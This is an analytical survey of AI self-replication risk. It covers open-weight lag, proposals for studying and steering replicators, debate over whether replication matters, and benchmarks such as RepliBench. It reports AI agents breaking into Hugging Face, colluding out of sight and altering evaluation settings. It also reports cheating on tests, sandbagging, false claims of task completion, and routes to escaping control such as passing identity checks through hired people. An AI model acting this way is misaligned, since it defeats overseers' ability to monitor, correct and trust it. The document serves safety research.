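Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to a general index of ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had come out by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows daily and shrinks when someone publishes a stronger open-weight model. Earlier flagship open-weight releases were mostly two to six months behind at launch.

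The lag also depends on the ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on the group's hacking index. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, had reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two results do not show a trend, because the July report used different tests and earlier models.

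None of these measures covers replication. The closest is probably the length of task a model can finish by itself, since a replicator has to keep working for a long time without help. Using data from METR, Mozilla estimates that open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. It also finds that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. This extrapolation is fragile because developers who are behind can imitate what has already worked, and they lose that advantage as they catch up.

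Claude Mythos Preview shows how one company can use the lag between closed and open models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability and offered it to selected defenders. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similarly large jump in AISI's tests that month, but a company with a closed model can still monitor its customers and cut them off. The arrival of comparable open weights mattered more, and that came about five months after Anthropic's announcement. By then, Fasano and colleagues report, the defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Withholding the model probably did little to delay the open-weight GLM-5.3, but it let defenders use the ability first.

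One closed laboratory's restraint therefore gives roughly three to seven months before people can run a similar model without supervision. The delay may be somewhat longer if the laboratory had the model privately before anyone measured it. If the model could replicate, researchers could spend those months watching it try on an isolated network. Cloud companies could check whether their sign-up procedures would stop it, and agree on whom to call when they found a copy. As long as the lag lasts, researchers can use each new closed model to see what open-weight models will be able to do a few months later.

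Some defensive work takes too long to finish in time. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* notes that, by Anthropic's own account, securing critical infrastructure may take years. But open release has not yet led to any known disaster. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Yet by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. However, a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

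### Open models for defenders

Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, helped build an experimental worm that runs on open-weight models. According to *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, in U of T Engineering News, his team wanted to test the common assumption that small, freely available models are too weak to do real damage. Papernot concluded that the threat is not limited to the most advanced models. But in an interview published in August 2026 he opposed restricting open models, arguing that researchers need them to build defences.

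Hugging Face had already run into this problem. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when the company investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, leading American models declined to help because of their safeguards, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. An investigator asks many of the same questions as an attacker, and a filter may not be able to tell them apart. An open-weight model also lets a company examine sensitive records on its own computers.

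Closed laboratories could meet part of this need by approving defenders in advance, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a small hosting company that isn't already approved may not have time to apply when it finds an unfamiliar agent on its servers. Papernot's argument is strongest for models of moderate ability, which attackers already have and which are good enough for much defensive work. It is weaker for a new model far better than anything attackers can get, since publishing it would help them too.

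### What "study and steer" could mean

An early essay in Quartz compared trying to stop an AI from repeating a bias embedded in it to telling teenagers not to have sex. The comparison also fits the view that a ban on replication will fail, since many people who expect teenagers to ignore such advice offer them contraception instead. The essay, which used "self-replication" to mean AI that builds other AI, such as Google's AutoML project, proposed no equivalent of contraception and recommended only that people think about the consequences in advance. Others have made more specific proposals, which are at very different stages of development.

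Contained experiments are the most advanced, because several groups have already run them. Researchers give an agent a network of test machines with no route to the internet, and record whether it copies itself and what the copies do. The network has no real customers, banks or police, so these experiments give little information about how long a replicator would survive outside. Spore.fun exposes its agents to real markets, but does not contain them. Hu and Fangting cite a study of these agents that recorded extinctions under market pressure and found that descendants of the same agent came to behave differently.

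Shared monitoring is much less developed. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing power, adding costs for fully automated participants, and checking for humans in sensitive settings. They do not say who would collect the data or what would count as unusual. Sharing matters because an agent with two servers at each of ten companies might look like an ordinary small customer to each. Cloud companies could follow the example of banks, which face a similar problem with money laundering and report suspicious transactions to a central authority. But many honest businesses also buy servers automatically, so such a system would raise many false alarms.

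Another idea is to give autonomous agents a lawful way to work. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a blockchain-based foundation for such agents, which currently have no identity of their own and cannot make contracts. An agent may control a wallet, but no court recognises it as the owner. Qu and colleagues consider a limited legal status, similar to a company's, under which people could sue an agent, fine it or require it to carry insurance, and authorities could seize its funds. For example, a translation agent might have to deposit $5,000, which a registry would use to compensate any customer the agent cheated. The people who launched the agent or profited from it would remain liable, so they could not use it to avoid responsibility. Qu and colleagues present this as an option for lawmakers and have not drafted a statute.

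Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. Companies would refuse to serve agents that nobody could delete. Hu and Fangting also borrow from wildlife law. Whoever recaptured an ownerless agent would become its owner, and some feral agents might gain protected status, as mustangs have in the United States.

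Developers may also be able to shape the dispositions of the systems most likely to spread. Qu and colleagues think that training a model to respect legal and ethical limits would make it less likely to turn to crime when crime pays better, though they do not consider this a complete safeguard. Developers already train ordinary models this way. People who hold the weights could undo the training, but many might not bother, since someone who launches a translation agent for profit has little reason to make it dishonest. A criminal would have a strong reason to undo it, and some researchers expect partial controls to favour the copies best at escaping them.

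### Objections to studying and steering

Supporters of prevention can reply that delay is valuable even if prevention eventually fails. Several developers acting together could delay replication for longer than the few months that one could alone, especially if they included those that publish weights. Someone who expects prevention to fail might answer that the earliest replicators would be clumsy, and that defenders would learn more by facing them early than by waiting for more capable ones. This is a risky way to learn unless people can be confident of removing the clumsy ones. Researchers could learn some of the same lessons from contained experiments during the delay.

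The claim that central control affects only the prevalence of replicators also gives considerable support to the case for prevention. A million agents committing fraud would be a crisis of a different order from the nuisance of a hundred selling blog posts, so a measure that kept the number low would be valuable. Qu and colleagues answer that even a few agents could have a disproportionate effect, as early malware did, which may be true but is a further reason to keep the number down.

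A more serious objection is that steering may require the control that its supporters expect to lose. A court can fine an agent only if it can reach the agent's money, and Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the network level. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists how to enforce rules on agents that control blockchain assets as an open question. Hu and Fangting tested their fictional standard by playing both its designers and its attackers, with help from language models. Each repair created something new to attack. In the last round, an agent hired people to pass identity checks for it and used an invented human heir to, in effect, inherit itself.

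Steering needs less control than prevention because it can work through the services that copies depend on. Even if nobody can find every copy, companies that issue digital currencies can freeze them, and hosting companies can refuse customers. Steering also benefits more from partial compliance. If nine out of ten developers train their models to obey the law, most replicators might start out law-abiding, whereas a strict ban fails if the tenth developer ignores it. But that advantage could disappear if the tenth developer's agents multiplied faster than the rest. Many of the tools for steering would also work equally well for prevention, because anyone who can freeze a replicator's money or close its accounts can use the same powers to stop it from spreading.

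Studying replicators could also help people build them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* warns about such agents, but it also lists their components and explains how a developer could profit from their offspring. To reduce this danger, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues withheld the code from the Toronto experiment, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, from everyone except defensive researchers they had vetted, and they began outreach before publication. These steps keep a working program away from casual imitators, but a skilled team can still learn from the paper that such a worm is possible. Security researchers often accept this risk because a software company can repair a flaw once it knows about it. No single company could secure the internet against replicators, so a study of them is easiest to justify when it tests a defence that cloud companies or other hosts could adopt.

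## The case that replication is not the danger to watch

Some researchers think replication is the wrong danger to worry about. Their view combines three claims that are easy to confuse, though a person can accept any of them and reject the others. The first is that researchers adopted ARA as a convenient measure of how capable agents were, and people later mistook the measure for a danger. The second is that *misaligned* systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, could do far more harm from inside the companies that run them than escaped copies could, because escaped copies would have little money and people would be hunting them. The third is that testers should spend their limited time on other abilities even if replication is a real danger.

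### A yardstick or a threat

The historical claim comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in a reply to Segerie's 2024 essay. Ngo wrote that researchers had introduced ARA mainly as a benchmark, because it roughly tracks other dangers and is easier to measure, and that people had since forgotten this. He added that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and co-wrote the 2023 report that defined ARA, had told him he regretted how much people treated ARA as a threat model in its own right. This second-hand account of a private conversation is reasonable evidence of what Christiano thought in 2024, but weaker evidence of what the whole team intended a year earlier.

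The team's work in 2023 supports both readings, so people who took ARA for a danger had not simply misunderstood the researchers. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* used ARA as a yardstick, with a threshold meant to bound the risk from a model even if someone had stolen its weights. It also lists what a large population of copies might do, such as train more advanced successors, get better at designing biological weapons, or run blackmail and ransomware on a huge scale. In a talk the same year, Beth Barnes described spreading and becoming hard to shut down as a stage in many of the most plausible threat models for the next few generations of AI.

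Barnes explained the reasoning more carefully in a podcast interview, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024). She said METR was looking for the earliest way that models could do great damage, even if it was "not the most likely place that most of the risk comes from". An agent that can gather money, run many copies of itself and pass notes between them needs less skill to be dangerous than a model confined to separate conversations, so dangerous agents of this kind should appear first.

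She also described ARA as the point at which safety tests stop being reliable. Suppose testers spend three weeks trying to get a model to help design a biological weapon, and fail. If the model can replicate, its copies might keep trying for years with far more money, and find a method the testers missed. This is a better reason to care about ARA than convenience, and it holds even if the copies do no harm by spreading.

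### Rogue copies compared with systems that companies run

Ngo's main argument was about models of roughly human ability or slightly above. Rogue copies of such models would operate on the margins of society, evading people who wanted to delete them. To remain important, they would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories with far fewer chips. If they became rich enough to buy a lot of computing power, the police would notice. Meanwhile, companies would be using millions of other models, some perhaps misaligned, for sensitive work, including building better AI. Ngo compared rogue agents to North Korea's weapons programme during an arms race between the United States and China, which would be a real problem but a smaller one, and would fall further behind as the other two countries advanced. He made an exception for superintelligent systems, whose replication he thought would be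 terrible.

A shortage of chips would severely handicap rogue agents. If a company trained a new model in three months on 100,000 chips, agents with 1,000 chips of the same kind would need 25 years to do the same training, even if they could use scattered chips as efficiently as a data centre does. But they might not need to train anything, since they could switch to each better open-weight model as it came out. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) adds that more efficient ways of running models may reduce the hardware needed. Rogue agents could therefore remain a few months behind the leading laboratories instead of falling further back.

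Another writer updated Ngo's argument in 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The writer estimated that the leading companies already use more than a tenth of all AI computing power and might use over half within a few years. The writer forecast that rogue agents will never hold more than 1% of the computing power that people use to run AI models, and will never produce the most capable model. The writer gave no calculation for this forecast, which depends on companies securing their own computers and being free to use their best models for defence. The writer also thought that early rogue agents might reduce the risk of human extinction by alarming people while the agents were still weak. A reader disagreed, expecting people to get used to them as a background nuisance.

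Other readers objected that a worm only has to break in, copy itself and hide, not compete with a laboratory at research. One of them, who works in computer security, estimated that at least two-thirds of companies could not hold out against a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks. Many of this reader's clients call because they are already under attack, which skews the sample, but the estimate allows for that.

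The writer then narrowed the claim to models behind the leading edge, and agreed that a leading model able to replicate would need much closer scrutiny. This is a large concession, because a leading model that copies itself out of a laboratory is one of the cases that supporters of prevention fear most. The remaining argument gives fairly good reason to doubt that copies of ordinary models could take over the world, but much less reason to doubt that they could cause billions of dollars in damage, as WannaCry and NotPetya did with no intelligence.

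### Whether people would hunt rogue agents

Ngo assumed that humans would try to remove rogue agents. Another participant in the 2024 exchange put the chance of a determined campaign against autonomous AI at only about 60%, and knew of no country that bans an otherwise law-abiding AI system from operating by itself. Removing the agents would require help from dozens of governments, or attacks on computers in countries that refused. The public might not care much, since people keep using the products of technology billionaires they dislike. If rogue agents behaved like small businesses, anyone who wanted to delete them would face demands to prove harm.

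Ngo answered that the response would depend on scale, because agents spending millions of dollars on computing would look like organised crime and attract the same attention. Both may be right, since governments might break up the large operations and ignore the small ones, leaving roughly the persistent low-level population that Segerie predicted. Ngo thought a nuisance of that size was trivial beside the benefits of AI, but Segerie was more worried about what the agents might evolve into.

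A related worry is that rogue agents could undermine an attempt to slow AI development. Governments can find and question the people who work at AI companies, but a population of rogue agents could continue AI research without employing anyone. One participant guessed that powerful AI systems at large would make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. Ngo replied that any world able to pause AI development could also restrict rogue agents. That seems right for large training runs, since the same controls on chips would stop both companies and rogue agents. The argument is less convincing for small copies on ordinary computers, but those would also be the least able to advance AI.

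The events of 2026 provide little evidence on any of this. After the Hugging Face break-in, California had a company to sue, but nobody has yet had to decide what to do about an agent that looks harmless and has no owner.

### How much computing power copies could steal

Arguments that rogue agents would be short of money mostly depend on the agents paying for their computers. One participant in the 2024 exchange suggested that agents good at hacking might seize more than 90% of the internet. Even if they did, most of the machines they seized could not run a leading model. The chips that can run one are valuable enough for their owners to notice someone else using them, and a company that lost control of a data centre could switch it off and reinstall everything.

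The incidents of 2026 weaken this reply somewhat. The writer who forecast the 1% limit also conceded that companies had set up much of their training hardware negligently early in the year, and blamed this for the Hugging Face break-in, so valuable hardware is not always well guarded. Stealing enough hardware is easier for smaller models, which run on any computer with a decent graphics card. The Toronto team's experimental worm ran on open-weight models of this sort. Neither incident shows what share of the world's computing power agents could take, or how long they could keep it.

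### Misaligned systems inside laboratories

An AI system inside a laboratory may already have much of what a rogue agent would have to earn or steal. One participant in the 2024 exchange warned that companies might by default give such systems wide access and few controls. A model could then do serious harm in its assigned role, even if it could not keep itself running on the internet without help.

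Barnes made a similar point in an interview published in June 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Companies usually test a model for dangerous abilities shortly before its public release. By then the model has existed for some time, so thieves may have stolen it and employees may have put it to work. A company could also build a series of very dangerous models for internal use without outsiders knowing. Barnes suggested that delaying a release could increase the danger, because release lets independent experts examine a model and raise the alarm. The company can still withdraw a closed model afterwards.

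The strongest support so far for watching systems inside laboratories is the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was running. METR investigated in August 2026 and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers and changed evaluation settings. A rogue agent funded by freelance work could not have paid for anything on that scale. But METR thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored, and as far as anyone can tell, they were not trying to seize control of the company.

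That motive fits an explanation in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a commentary on METR's May 2026 study of "rogue deployments" (models running inside AI companies without the company's permission). Developers train models to pursue solutions very aggressively, which in practice means rewarding them for convincing people that they have solved a problem. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. A model might therefore take extra computing power to get a better score, even if it had no interest in freedom or survival.

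A rogue deployment can also be a form of replication. A model that starts an unauthorised copy of itself on its developer's servers needs no income and does not have to move its weights across the internet. Ngo contrasted replicating agents with misaligned systems inside institutions, but the same system could be both. Someone who accepts his argument still has a reason to watch for copying, mainly in the developer's data centres.

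### Why METR turned to AI research

By mid-2024 METR was concentrating on whether models could speed up AI research, for instance by doing as much in a day as an engineer at a leading laboratory. Barnes told Filan that once models could do this, any other danger might follow very quickly. Anyone who stole such a model could also use it to develop the abilities it lacked.

In October of that year, Barnes (2024) also argued in *METR Updates & Research Directions* that a rogue agent would need to be very reliable, while a laboratory could benefit from a model that often made mistakes. On a set of AI research tasks, her team found that the newest Claude model did much better when testers split its eight hours into separate half-hour attempts and kept only the best. A laboratory can discard failed attempts, but an agent that gets its hosting account closed, or sends a scam email to a police officer,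 cannot undo the failure. Models should therefore become useful for speeding up research before they can survive without help.

Replication is also hard to test realistically. Barnes gave the example of an agent that has to find criminals willing to rent it servers while a government tries to stop them. METR cannot let a model do business with criminals, and a simplified exercise loses much of what makes the real task difficult. By contrast, the people who understand AI research also know how to test models. Renting a server is probably easier to test than most dangers, as Ngo argued, but earning money and evading pursuit are not.

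METR's new focus, faster AI research, is another measure that people could mistake for a danger. Barnes called it a "type error" to describe faster research as a threat model, because the research mainly brings other dangers closer. She saw it as a way to judge how much warning people would have, although she conceded that greatly accelerated research would be frightening in itself.

A year later, METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called tracking this acceleration "a top priority". It described a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the result is a good reason to measure research speed directly instead of asking researchers how much AI helps them.

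### METR's verdict on GPT-5

METR kept assessing replication after it changed its focus. In 2025 it spent three weeks examining GPT-5 for three dangers: speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, deceiving researchers about its abilities or sabotaging their work, and "rogue replication". OpenAI reports that METR tentatively judged all three unlikely, "with some margin".

Much of METR's evidence about the risk of replication came from measuring GPT-5's general autonomy. METR estimated that the model succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 15 minutes, with an uncertainty range of about one hour to four and a half hours. The estimate for OpenAI's earlier model o3 was 1 hour and 30 minutes. METR considered GPT-5's level of autonomy far too low for any of the three dangers. In 2023, the team had instead used replication tasks to measure general autonomy.

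METR had to consider whether GPT-5 was hiding its abilities. An automated monitor reviewed the model's written reasoning in 789 runs and found no clear sign of deliberate underperformance, though GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was taking a test. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances about how it had trained the model. METR thought it very unlikely that GPT-5 had successfully deceived it, but did not rule this out.

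METR expected its conclusions to hold for further progress about as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5, which increased task length by half. At the rate Mozilla estimated for closed models, a doubling every 5.5 months, that increase takes a little over three months. The conclusions were therefore reassuring about GPT-5 and perhaps its immediate successor, but they provide almost no evidence about the models of late 2026, which would manage tasks of about 17 hours if the trend continued. In 2024 Barnes had said she was comfortable with models that could not do what a person does in a day, and probably with somewhat more capable ones, up to weeks of work.

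METR added that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to introduce safeguards would already have passed. GPT-5 was in use inside OpenAI before METR received access, and someone could have stolen it by then. This supports watching laboratories from the inside, but it equally supports testing for replication earlier, during training.

### What a failed replication test rules out

One participant who shared many of Ngo's doubts still defended ARA as a threshold. A system that cannot set itself up on a server and keep itself running is unlikely to do anything much worse without human help. A single set of tests could therefore rule out many dangers, with less work than testing for each one.

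Ngo agreed that a model unable to replicate was mostly safe in this sense, but he put that down to how easy replication is. He thought most people could do the tasks involved in buying computing power. The participant replied that it would take a decent software engineer, and Ngo conceded the point. He still expected a wide gap between replicating and the expert hacking that more serious scenarios require. The tests would also miss some dangers. In her 2023 talk, Barnes gave the examples of a model that helps someone build a biological weapon and a chatbot that pushes many users in one direction, neither of which needs to be able to run a server.

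A replication test is also informative mainly when the model fails. If a model fails, a range of autonomous harms is unlikely. If it passes, testers can't tell whether it can barely rent a server or is close to doing something much worse. The case for using ARA as a low-effort safety check was therefore strongest in 2023, when METR's agents could complete only the easiest of its 12 tasks, and it weakens as models learn to do the rest.

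## Tests of the separate skills that replication needs

The disagreement about ARA is partly about whether AI systems can replicate at all. Most of the early evidence comes from *component tests*, each of which measures one skill that replication would need, such as renting a server or passing an identity check. The best models of early 2023 failed nearly all of these tests, while the best models of summer 2025 succeeded more often than not. But a model could pass every component test and still be unable to do the steps in a row, on the real internet, with people trying to stop it.

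### Why testers split the task

A fully realistic test of replication would release a self-copying program onto the internet, and if the program worked, the testers might not be able to remove it. A component test measures one skill on a sealed network, with an imitation bank or hosting company, so nothing spreads if the agent succeeds.

Splitting the task also saves time and money. If an agent attempts the whole sequence and fails to open an email account, it stops there, and the testers learn nothing about whether it can install software. In a component test, they can give it an account and start it at the next step.

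Separate scores also show progress that a single pass-or-fail test of the whole sequence would miss. A model that fails at the first step and a model that fails only at the last would both score zero on that test. If successive models' scores on the separate skills rise from 10% to 70% over two years, people have some warning before any model completes the sequence.

### The first tests

Kinniment and colleagues tried this approach in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, the 2023 report that defined ARA. They tested four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, on 12 tasks that they considered easier than replication. The easiest task was finding a password in a file system, and one of the hardest was retraining a small open-weight model to handle longer texts. Each agent attempted each task once, and a person graded the result as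 complete, partly complete or incomplete.

The agents succeeded in nine of the 48 attempts. All four found the password. At least one agent made a phone call through an online service, looked up a fact on Wikipedia, and listed the day's most-read news stories. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet, setting up a language model on a rented server, and writing a new agent.

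Most of the failures were failures to adapt. The agents often made sensible plans but could not recover when something went wrong. One agent ended more than half of its failed tasks repeating the same actions. Others invented results, blamed an error on the wrong cause, or accidentally shut down their own program.

The testers intervened in two ways that affect what the results mean. They simulated risky steps, for example by playing a person the agent was trying to deceive. They also overrode refusals, because they wanted to measure ability rather than willingness. For example, they replaced "I cannot complete this task" with a sentence in which the agent agreed to make a plan. The team concluded that the four agents were far from capable of ARA, but that the tests could not rule out ARA in the next generation of models.

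Google DeepMind tested similar abilities under the name "self-proliferation". *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first Gemini models, reports only that agents were not close to succeeding on most of the tasks. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a more precise method in which they divided each challenge into milestones and tested those separately as well.

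*Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on an open-weight model, gives results for three models on ten challenges with 45 milestones in total. Gemini 1.0 Ultra passed 16 milestones, Gemma 2 passed 22 and the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 25. None of them completed a challenge from start to finish, although Gemini 1.5 Pro passed every milestone in two challenges.

The testers also estimated how many bits of information an expert would have to supply for a model to finish all ten challenges. The answer to a yes-or-no question is at most one bit. Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have needed 13,026 bits and Gemini 1.5 Pro 11,046, the latter being enough to store about 1,400 characters of plain text. The newer model passed 56% more milestones but needed only 15% less help. Much of the difficulty probably lay in steps that neither model could do, so counting milestones made the progress look faster than it was.

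### RepliBench

A much larger set of tests, the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, followed in April 2025. The Institute designed it with a method that engineers use to study accidents. An engineer starts with the accident, such as a plane crash, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In RepliBench, the "accident" is an AI system that replicates, and working backwards leads to four kinds of skill:

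- **Obtaining weights:** taking a copy of the model's own weights out of a controlled environment.
- **Obtaining resources:** getting the money or computing power to run new copies.
- **Replicating onto compute:** installing a working copy on another computer.
- **Persistence:** keeping access to that computer and avoiding human control for a long time.

These four areas contain 20 families of tasks, many with easier and harder variants. The Institute's announcement gives the total number of tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another, and the survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses 86. One family comes close to testing replication as a whole, because the agent must install a working copy of itself, which must then do the same.

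The Institute tested seven leading models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when given only the hardest variants. These scores are *pass@10*, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This measure is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. It is a reasonable test of whether a model is capable of a skill, but a poor measure of how reliably the model can use it.

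The models did best where a task had a clear interface. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, choose a suitably sized server and handle cryptocurrency payments. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the identity check that financial companies use for new customers. The models also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get weights past more realistic defences. The Institute expected the identity-check scores to improve substantially, because developers had released better image generators since the tests.

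The Institute argues that a model that cannot do all of these tasks probably cannot replicate, so a developer could cite failure as evidence that a model is safe in this respect. But the Institute also wrote, in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate or would try to.

Even a failed test rules out replication only if every route requires the skill being tested. An agent that rents its model never has to obtain weights. An agent that keeps its money in cryptocurrency may be able to avoid banks, though it still has to find a hosting company that accepts the payment. A model that fails the identity check may therefore lose only some routes to replication.

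### Newer scores

The most recent published RepliBench scores are from the third quarter of 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These rates are averages over ten attempts, a stricter measure than the pass@10 used for the April results, so the two sets of scores cannot be compared directly.

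The top five models were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at installing copies and keeping access to the computers. These last two skills most distinguish replication from ordinary office work, which may be why they improved later.

Models' general autonomy rose over much the same period. According to the Institute, in late 2023 models completed under 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The similar rise supports Ngo's view that replication tests largely measure other abilities.

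System cards from 2026 give less direct evidence about these skills. The headline ratings in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cover hacking, biological and chemical risk, and self-improvement, but not replication, because the company decided in 2025 to stop setting a threshold for it. The ratings show how well a model could break into a computer, but not whether it could earn the money to rent one.

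*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, September 2025), a smaller benchmark, sorts models into six levels of replication, numbered 0 to 5. At level 0 an agent copies a file into the same folder, at level 2 it copies itself into a neighbouring *container* (a sealed-off environment on the same network), and at level 5 it manages copies across many systems. A parallel scale for persistence runs from a copy that stops when its parent does to one that survives in the hardware.

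Eight models attempted five tasks each and passed 26 of the 40. Raizada and colleagues report that the models reached level 2 on both scales, but none of the five tasks tests a higher level, so the result doesn't show the models' limits. The tasks are also modest, since two of the three that measure persistence or starting a new program accept a harmless script in place of a copy of the agent.

SOCK's overall score is hard to interpret because it combines success with speed, stealth and low use of computing resources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two of the five tasks but tied for first with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but came last. Raizada and colleagues explain that it was slow and went over its resource budget on two tasks, which sharply lowered its score. The number of tasks passed is a better guide to whether a model can replicate, because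 a model that copies itself slowly has still replicated.

### Why separate skills do not simply add up

Suppose replication takes ten steps and an agent succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If success or failure at one step does not change the odds at another, the agent has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of completing all ten. An agent can therefore score well on every separate skill and still usually fail at the whole sequence.

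Retries can greatly improve the agent's chance of completing all ten steps. If it can retry each failed step once, and the retry is as likely to work as the first try, its success rate at each step rises from 90% to 99%. Its chance of completing all ten is then about 90%.

| Success rate at each step | All ten steps, one try each | All ten steps, one retry allowed at each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 66% |
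| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

The table also shows why a model's ability to replicate could seem to arrive suddenly. A rise from 90% to 99% in the score for each skill looks small on a chart of component scores, but it raises success at the whole sequence from about one attempt in three to nine in ten.

A retry only helps if the agent notices that it has failed and can still try again. An agent can correct a mistyped command in seconds, but it may be unable to replace a closed hosting account. The agents of 2023 often didn't notice their failures, because they invented results and then had no reason to repeat the step.

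Failures can also be linked. An agent might misunderstand how a particular server is set up and then fail at everything it tries there. If all the failures happened on one server in ten, the agent would complete the whole sequence 90% of the time, instead of the 35% expected if failures were independent, but retrying on the bad server would not help. At the other extreme, every run might contain exactly one failure, at a different step each time. Each step would still succeed 90% of the time, but the agent would never complete the sequence. An agent that scores 90% on each of ten separate skills could therefore complete the whole sequence anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time.

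Component tests rule out one important kind of linked failure, in which an agent loses information that it needs at a later step. In 2023 some agents lost track of passwords, or handed a job to a copy of themselves without passing on the account details the copy needed. An agent that loses a password at the second step of a full attempt could fail at the eighth step as a result, but testers who start the agent at the eighth step give it the password.

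An agent that always fails one required step can't replicate, however well it does on the others. If it succeeds 99% of the time at nine steps and never at the tenth, its average score is 89%, but it has no chance of completing the sequence. RepliBench's results in April 2025 roughly fit this pattern, with strong scores in many task families and complete failure at the identity check. A model's lowest scores are therefore the best place to start when judging how close it is to replicating, followed by whether it could avoid those steps.

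OpenAI's accounts of its models' hacking skills suggest that once models can do the separate parts of a task, models that can do the whole task may follow within months. In July 2026, the company reported that two of its GPT-5.6 models could find vulnerabilities and build parts of an attack, but could not carry out a complete attack on well-defended targets by themselves. Eight weeks later it released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step direction. The two descriptions do not come from the same test, so the comparison is imprecise.

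In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether short tests can predict failures in longer ones. They scored 13 models on 29 tasks that measured unwanted motives, dangerous abilities and skill at evading monitors. One task measured replication, split into parts such as finding the agent's own files and copying them between machines. They multiplied the scores for motive, ability and evasion because they thought a loss of control would require all three. They then compared the result with how often each model did something harmful without being caught in 400 longer simulated cases.

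The correlation across models was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. It fell to 0.57 when the researchers compared individual models in individual scenarios. These results are fairly good evidence that component tests can rank models by risk, but weaker evidence about replication, which made up only a small part of the score. Huang and colleagues also averaged the scores within each of the three factors instead of multiplying them, so a model's strength in one skill could offset the complete absence of another.

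### What component tests can miss

The AI Security Institute warns that its tests may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot retrain them, gives them less computing time than they could use, and does not always build a special scaffold. In late 2024, the best scaffolds from outside developers raised average success on a standard set of programming problems by almost 40% over a basic scaffold. Someone who wanted a model to replicate could spend months on such improvements.

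Further training can also unintentionally raise scores. In 2023 the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more replication tasks than an early version, after OpenAI had trained it to be more helpful and less harmful, not to replicate.

A refusal can look like a lack of ability. During the RepliBench tests, some models claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, and some skipped parts that seemed unethical. Others noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue. A tester who counts these as ordinary failures will underestimate what the model could do if someone trained it not to refuse.

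The more worrying possibility is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs badly because it is being tested. Models can do this when told to. To see whether they also do it unprompted, the Institute used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 records of past tests. The monitor found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, though a few models noticed the test and behaved differently. The check could have missed a model that sandbagged without writing down its reasons.

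Huang and colleagues found a similar gap between noticing a test and acting on it. On a scale from 0 to 1, their models averaged 0.71 for situational awareness but only 0.18 for sandbagging. Situational awareness included recognising whether they were being tested or in use, and whether a monitor was present. The low sandbagging average is reassuring about most models, but a developer who relies on a failed replication test needs to know whether the particular model that failed it was sandbagging.

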